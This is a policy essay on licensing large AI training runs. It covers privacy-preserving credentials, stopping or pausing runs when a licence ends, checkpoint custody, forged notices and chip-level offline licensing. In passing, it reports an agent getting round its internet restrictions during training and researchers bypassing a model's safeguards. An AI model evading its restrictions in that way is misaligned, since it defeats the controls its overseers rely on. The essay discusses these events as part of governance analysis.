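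A status list can cover millions of credentials, which makes it hard for the issuer to guess which one a checker is looking up. With only 12 live licences, the issuer could often guess correctly, but it should already know where its licence holders are training.

A greater concern is what other operators can learn from the position number. It is unique to the licence, so two operators can compare it and recognise the same holder, unless the issuer gives each copy in a batch its own position. An operator can also keep looking up the number after its own job has ended, so a competitor would find out at once if the issuer suspended the developer's licence.

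Holders could in principle use zero-knowledge proofs to show that a credential is still valid without revealing its position. Looker and colleagues consider these methods too hard to scale at present and note that they have no standard. A dozen licences would be too few to cause scaling problems, but operators in several countries would still need a standard to keep their software compatible.

The simpler methods are the most mature. The description of BBS is still a draft at the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), the research counterpart of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet.

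| Method | Described by | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Salted hashes | Fett and colleagues | IETF Proposed Standard since November 2025 |
| Status lists | Looker and colleagues | Approved by the IETF and being edited for publication in November 2026 |
| BBS signatures | IRTF | Research draft, at revision 10 in January 2026 |
| Range proofs with BBS | Bormann | One author's draft from June 2026, with some parts unwritten |

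### The cryptographers' objection to the wallet

The wallet's designers chose ordinary signatures with salted hashes. *Cryptographers' Feedback on the EU Digital Identity’s ARF #200*, reposted by prplcdclnw, argues that this design cannot meet all of the regulation's privacy requirements and needs a larger redesign. It proposes anonymous credentials instead, such as those built on BBS, which let people prove facts about themselves without being identified. Lehmann accepts that batches of copies can stop websites from linking a user's visits, but calls them expensive and cumbersome. Batches also fail to prevent linking if a website shares what it has seen with the issuer.

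Most of the explanations for the wallet's design come from its critics. Flamini and colleagues explain that a wallet holding a national identity card must meet the highest security level and use cryptography from an officially agreed list. Zero-knowledge proofs are not on the list, and the secure chips that protect users' keys do not support them. The researchers add that most uses of an identity card, such as opening a bank account, reveal the person's identity anyway. Moro, in *So Many Anonymous Credentials, So Little Adoption*, likewise blames low adoption on existing technology and institutions, not just indifference to privacy.

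The critics tried to solve the hardware problem in *Follow-up to Cryptographers' Feedback on the EUDI ARF* (2024), which discusses how to combine anonymous credentials with the secure chips already in phones. Flamini and colleagues now consider the problem solved and see standardisation as the remaining obstacle. Bormann cites a specification for zero-knowledge proofs that the European Commission's wallet experts have begun drafting, so the two sides have moved closer. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) noted in *Digital Identity Wallets* (December 2025) that anonymous credentials were not yet in wide use.

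Flamini and colleagues concede that unlinkability, which prevents anyone from connecting separate uses of a credential, makes misuse easier because people can share the credential unnoticed. Tying it to a key locked inside one phone makes sharing harder, but a company with a licence could still sign on behalf of a borrower. If nobody could connect separate uses of the licence, the issuer would have one less way to detect the lending.

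### Counting compute without a common identifier

Unlinkable showings would also prevent the shared ledger from adding up a holder's compute across operators. Suppose a holder with a cap of 10^26 FLOP orders 5 × 10^25 from each of four operators and gives each one a valid BBS range proof. The ledger would accept all four reservations because they could belong to four different licences, even though they total twice the cap.

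Kalos and Bernstein describe a compromise through the example of a hypothetical company that buys hazardous chemicals. The company uses a different pseudonym with each vendor, so the vendors can't work out its secret formulas by combining their sales records. The vendors report every purchase to a safety monitor, and the company shares the secret number used to calculate its pseudonyms only with that monitor. *A Brief Note on Cryptographic Pseudonyms for Anonymous Credentials* (Mayrhofer, Lehmann and shelat, 2025) also discusses pseudonyms for the EU wallet.

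In an AI version, the ledger would be the monitor. In a toy example, operator A's public number is 2, operator B's is 3 and the holder's secret is 5. The pseudonym is the operator's number raised to the power of the secret, mod 23, so it is 2^5 mod 23 = 9 at A and 3^5 mod 23 = 13 at B. With numbers of realistic size, A and B couldn't tell that the two pseudonyms belong to the same holder. The ledger holds the secret, so it can calculate both pseudonyms and add up the two reservations. The holder can't invent a second secret to get more compute, because the issuer signs a sealed version of the first one and each proof shows that the pseudonym was calculated from that signed secret.

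An issuer could get much the same result with ordinary signatures by giving each operator's copy of the licence a different random reference number and telling the ledger which numbers belong together. The holder would lose only its privacy from the issuer. If 50 licences a year each needed copies for four operators, the issuer would sign 200 files a year.

The ledger also makes the range proof largely unnecessary, because the operator can use it to check whether an order is allowed without seeing the cap. The ledger check is more useful because it compares the order with what is left of the cap, while a range proof covers only the whole cap. Range proofs would be useful if governments wanted an international body to keep the ledger but did not trust it with the figures. The body could then hold sealed commitments to the cap and the reservations, and the licence holder would prove with each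 order that the total reserved did not exceed the cap.

### How much secrecy is possible with so few licences

Unlinkable signatures prevent operators from linking their records of a licence holder only if the operators don't know who the holder is. Fett and colleagues point out that unlinkability fails when the fields shown identify the user. An AI operator must establish that its customer is the licence holder, and it also sees the customer's accounts and payments, so two operators could link their records by comparing customer names. A legal ban on sharing such information, including with an operator's own model developers, would protect the holder better than unlinkable signatures if someone enforced it.

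The operator also learns a lot by measuring its own share of the run and the traffic to other data centers. Few companies can afford 100,000 chips, so a rival could probably make a fair estimate of the total. If governments also published each licence's holder, cap and dates so that outsiders could question it, the main things left to hide would be the other sites, the payers and the safety conditions, which salted hashes can already hide. The ledger could enforce conditions that the operator would otherwise have to enforce. For example, if a licence requires a safety test halfway through the run, the ledger could reject reservations beyond half the cap until the holder has passed the test.

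## When a licence ends in the middle of a training run

If a licence requires a safety test halfway through a training run and the model fails it, the operator has to stop 100,000 chips. It may also have to stop them because the issuer has withdrawn the licence or the run has outlasted it. Stopping is technically easy, since developers already save their work every few minutes. It is harder to decide who keeps the half-trained model and who pays for the idle chips, especially if the order to stop was a mistake.

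### Checkpoints and the cost of stopping

A checkpoint is a saved copy of everything the software needs to continue training. It contains the model's parameters, the running averages that determine how far to adjust each parameter, and the position reached in the training data. A common arrangement uses 12 bytes per parameter, four for the parameter and four for each of two running averages. A model with 10^12 parameters has a checkpoint of about 12 terabytes under this arrangement, six times the size of the finished model. To resume, the software loads the checkpoint onto the chips and continues from the same step.

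Developers need checkpoints because hardware fails. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, the example cluster of 100,000 chips would fail about every half hour. An old rule of thumb gives the best time between checkpoints:

interval = √(2 × time to save × average time between failures).

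If saving takes two minutes, the interval between saves is √(2 × 2 × 30), or about 11 minutes. This interval minimizes the total time spent on saving and repeating lost work.

An operator that cut the power without warning would destroy at most about 11 minutes of work, worth $37,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Leaving the chips idle costs far more, at $4.8 million a day. The licence holder may also lose its booking if the operator rents the chips to someone else.

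Companies have paused training for weeks at a time. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI stopped another training run after an agent got round its internet restrictions. These pauses are good evidence that a large developer can stop training and start again, but weaker evidence about the losses a licensing authority's order would cause, because the companies chose what to pause and for how long.

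### Expiry, suspension and revocation

A licence can expire mid-run simply because training is slower than planned, so its expiry is not evidence of danger. Suppose an issuer grants 35 days for the example run, which should take 29 days at 40% utilisation. If utilisation falls to 30%, the run needs 39 days, but its total compute is still within the cap. The issuer can extend the end date without raising the cap.

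American export licences work much like this. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control office, usually grants them for four years, and a holder can ask for more time while the licence is still valid. BIS will not change the parties or the destination when it extends a licence. An issuer of AI training licences could add a rule that if the holder applies a week before the end date, the licence continues until the issuer answers. Without that rule, a $140 million run could end because an overworked office had not replied.

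A takeover can also end a permission early. A company can keep its export licence after a name change if BIS approves, but it has to apply again if its owner changes. The issuer of a training licence would want the same rule, since the new owner could be a company it had refused a licence. The run could continue while the issuer reviewed the new application if the new owner had no access to the model.

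A suspension lasts only while the issuer investigates a problem, such as a late safety report, so the operator's response should be easy to reverse.

An issuer can revoke a licence because of misconduct, danger or a change of policy. BIS treats an export licence obtained with a false statement as void from the day it was issued. Under the same rule, a front company's training run would have been unlicensed from the start, and the operator should not hand over the checkpoint. BIS can also revoke a licence when nobody has broken the rules, for instance for reasons of foreign policy (BIS 2011). A holder who loses a licence this way has a fair claim to its own work or to compensation. When the reason is danger, the issuer may have to act before it knows whether anybody is at fault.

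### Goods already on the way

Export officials have long had to decide what to do with goods that are at sea when permission to export them ends. Their decision depends on whether the government has changed a general rule or revoked one company's licence.

When BIS tightens a general rule, it usually lets shipments already under way continue. In September 2025 it extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms those companies own. Thompson Hine's *BIS Expands Entity List End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) quotes the new rule's savings clause, which protects existing transactions. The clause covered goods already aboard a carrier on 29 September under actual orders. Another savings clause, described in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Restricted to 32 More Entities* (2025), covered goods under way on 12 September only if the transaction was complete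 by 14 October.

BIS can revoke any export licence without notice, stop a shipment at any stage, and order goods already on the way to be returned or unloaded at any port of call. BIS's *§ 764.6 Protective administrative measures* also allows it to temporarily deny a party's export privileges, beyond a single licence, when necessary to prevent an imminent violation.

The distinction makes sense for AI. If legislators lowered the threshold for needing a licence from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, a run that had started lawfully could be allowed to finish. But if the issuer revoked a particular licence because the model looked dangerous, the run should stop. Unlike a machine being shipped, a model may become more capable with every day of training, so a savings clause for AI needs a compute limit as well as a date.

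The September 2025 rule also included a grace period for some transactions, which according to BIS (2025) was due to end on 28 November. On 10 November the government suspended the whole rule for a year, so companies that had used the grace period never had to interrupt those transactions that autumn. Any that stopped immediately turned out not to have needed to. Policy changes are often reversed like this, which is a good reason to allow time before they take effect.

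### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The clearest recent case of a sudden government order involved finished AI models. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, to selected partners. Three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time, it received a letter ordering it to deny both models to every foreign national, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

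Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The government eased the restriction on Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell one company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Anthropic had not needed a licence before, so the order did not revoke one. The essay casts doubt on whether the law allowed this, because a user who sends a question to a model never receives the model itself. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls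 the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The government and Anthropic disagree about whether the order was justified. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get round Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says that weaker models could find the same ones, but it has an interest in the matter, and it still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the government reversed its decision after Anthropic eased officials' concerns about people getting round the safeguards.

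The order depended on a fact that the company couldn't check, so the company applied it to everyone. A notice to stop a training run should therefore name things that an operator can look up, such as the licence's serial number and the sites. The government did this when it partially restored access to Mythos 5. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes the terms, which attached a list of organisations that could use the model without a licence and also covered their foreign employees.

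The case also shows how slow the courts are compared with a training run. Harvard Law Review mentions a lawsuit filed against the order on 23 June, 11 days after the letter. The example cluster would complete 38% of its run in that time. A holder that wants to contest a revocation needs an appeal body that can decide within days.

But the order concerned the use of models, not their training. Anthropic could switch the models off and on again without losing anything in them. A company in the middle of a training run has also booked chips, which may not be available 19 days later.

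### What the operator can do

The table compares five responses for the example cluster.

| Response | Most training after the notice | Cost to an innocent holder |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate stop | None | Up to 11 minutes of work, then idle chips |
| Save and pause | Two minutes, 0.005% of the cap | Idle chips |
| Grace period of 24 hours | 3.5% of the cap | None if the issuer reverses its decision in time |
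| Finishing a stage set at 10% of the cap | 10% of the cap, about three days | Loss of the later stages |
| Custody of the saved model | None | Loss of control over the model |

**An immediate stop** is the easiest order to give and to check. The operator doesn't have to trust the holder's staff to save only what they should. But saving a checkpoint first takes two minutes, so an immediate stop adds very little safety in most cases. The exception is a run where the model is acting on the outside world, like OpenAI's agent in September. In that case the operator should cut the outside connection, which takes seconds, and then save the checkpoint.

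**Saving and pausing** the run lets the operator continue from where it stopped if the issuer restores the licence, or end it if the issuer doesn't. The objection is that an issuer can leave a pause in place indefinitely and destroy a company without having to justify a revocation. A week of idle chips costs $34 million, almost a quarter of the price of the run. A suspension should therefore lapse after a week unless the issuer renews it and gives reasons. The operator could reduce the cost by renting the chips out for short jobs during the pause.

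**A fixed grace period** gives an honest holder time to correct a mistake or appeal. It is the wrong response when the issuer ends a licence because the training looks dangerous, since it lets that training continue. Like the interval between status checks, the grace period should be measured in FLOP rather than hours, because a holder could do more training in the same number of hours by adding chips.

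**Finishing a stage** has technical advantages. Developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments towards the end of training, and a model stopped before that point performs worse than expected for its compute. The last stages may also include training the model to refuse harmful requests, so an unfinished model could be more dangerous if stolen. But some of a model's most worrying abilities may emerge in those stages too. This option suits cases of expiry or a change of policy, provided that the licence defines the stages in advance, because a holder free to define them would choose long ones.

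**Custody** deals with the checkpoint that the other responses leave behind. If the operator stops the example run after 20 days, the checkpoint contains 69% of the planned training. A holder that kept it could finish the training on 10,000 chips in about 90 days, perhaps at a data center that doesn't require licences. To prevent this, the operator can encrypt the checkpoint and split the key between the holder and the issuer, so that neither can decrypt it alone. The holder will worry about theft, since the checkpoint is its most valuable asset and the operator may be a competitor. Splitting the key removes much of that worry. Deleting the checkpoint would be safer still, but the training would then be lost even if the licence had been revoked by mistake.

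Custody works only if the licence holder has no earlier copy of the model. A run that saves a checkpoint every 11 minutes produces thousands of them, so the operator has to block large transfers to unlisted destinations from the first day. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe model locking, which would build this protection into the chips. The chips would encrypt the model during training, and it would run elsewhere only after an oversight body had supplied a key. They estimate that model locking needs one to five years of research.

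If a licence is suspended or revoked during a training run, the best default is to save a checkpoint and pause the run, whatever the reason. If the issuer suspects danger or a false application, it should then take custody of the checkpoint, and return it if the suspicion was wrong.

### False notices and mistakes

If the operator paused training for every revocation notice it received, anyone, including a rival company, could stop a run by sending a forged one. The operator should therefore not act on a notice without a valid signature until it has telephoned the issuer. If the signature is valid, the operator should pause first and then telephone. Even if the call reveals that somebody forged the notice with the issuer's stolen key, an hour's pause costs only $200,000.

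A genuine notice can still be wrong. A clerk might enter the wrong serial number, or the issuer might rely on a bad test result. If an operator obeys a validly signed notice, the law should protect it from claims by its customer. Otherwise the operator would have a financial reason to hesitate. The issuer should pay for the idle chips when the mistake was its own, which would also make it more careful.

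### Several operators and several countries

In a run spread over several operators, each site may hold part of the model, and the parts fit together only if every site saves them at the same training step. If one operator received the notice an hour before the others, the saved files might not match. It would be better to notify all the operators at once and set a stopping time ten minutes ahead. The shared ledger already records who has an open reservation, so it can supply the list of recipients. It should also reject new reservations immediately, or the holder could move the stopped part of the run to an operator that had not yet received the notice.

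A holder might instead take the checkpoint to another country and apply for a new licence there. American export rules restrict such moves by forbidding a holder to transfer its licence without written approval from BIS, which approves only one transfer per licence, and only to somebody subject to American jurisdiction. AI issuers would need to cooperate more closely, because the holder would be moving the model rather than the licence. Every application should state whether the run starts from an existing checkpoint and, if so, how much compute went into it and who licensed that compute. The second issuer could then ask the first why it had stopped the run.

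A second country may have good reason to license a developer whose licence was revoked elsewhere, for instance if the first country revoked it to favour a domestic company. If every revocation bound all other countries, the most heavy-handed authority could block companies abroad. It is more reasonable to require a short pause while the second issuer reads the first one's reasons.

### Chips that need a renewed licence

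All these responses depend on the operator being willing to stop. It may not be if it also holds the licence, or if its government has told it to continue. Some researchers therefore propose building the licence check into the chip, so that the chip stops working unless it regularly receives a new permission. This is called offline licensing, because the permission can be delivered on a memory stick to a data center with no internet connection.

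Ansari describes one design, in which thousands of tiny circuits on each chip hold an allowance of computation that shrinks as the chip works. To refill it, the issuer signs a new licence, and the circuit checks the signature against a public key stored permanently in the chip. The circuit also generates a random number that the new licence must include, so that nobody can reuse an old one. Ten thousand such circuits, with 40,000 transistors each, would take up 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100.

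The chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block an order to stop, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* points out. An attacker can block a browser's revocation check in the same way. If the chip instead needs a renewal to continue, blocking messages only makes it stop sooner.

The allowance determines how quickly a refusal takes effect. One chip in the example cluster does about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day. With an allowance of that size, the run would stop within a day of a refusal, but the issuer would have to sign 100,000 licences daily. Although a computer could sign them in minutes, officials couldn't read them all, and the signing key couldn't stay on an offline machine.

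Forgery is more serious when a chip checks the licence, because the chip will accept anything with the right signature, whereas an operator that suspects a forgery can telephone somebody. Al Ramiah and colleagues call fake licences a key risk and recommend secure key management. If the chip's public key is permanent, the issuer can't replace it after the matching private key is stolen.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that the chip could require signatures from several governments, or accept one from any member of a group. The choice affects the risk of both forgery and wrongful refusal. Suppose that, in a given year, each of five governments has a 2% chance of losing its key to the same thief and a 10% chance of refusing a licence that it should grant.

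| Signatures needed | Chance that the thief can forge a licence | Chance that a deserving holder gets none |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 9.6% | 0.001% |
| Three of five | 0.008% | 0.9% |
| All five | Almost zero | 41% |

Three of five looks by far the best in the invented figures, which assume that the governments fail independently. In practice, allies may refuse the same company together. If three of the five belonged to one alliance, they could license their own companies and block everyone else's.

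Offline licensing was not ready in 2026. In September 2025, Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom works for the campaign group PauseAI, thought a version in firmware, the chip's built-in software, could be ready within a year, but they rate its resistance to tampering as low. Stronger versions need the same kind of new hardware as reliable counting on the chip. That hardware is still years away and won't add these protections to the millions of chips already in use.

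The danger of wrongful shutdown grows with the number of chips that need a licence. If chips needed one for all work, the issuer could remotely shut down computers in hospitals, banks and universities, possibly in a country with which its government was in dispute. An expired certificate or a failed server could do the same by accident. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* therefore proposes a basic set of uses that a chip always allows, such as work on clusters too small to be dangerous or with models that authorities have signed as safe. Because no government could revoke these permissions, mistakes in them would be very hard to correct. If developers found a way to join many "small" clusters into a large one, the loophole could remain open for as long as the chips lasted.
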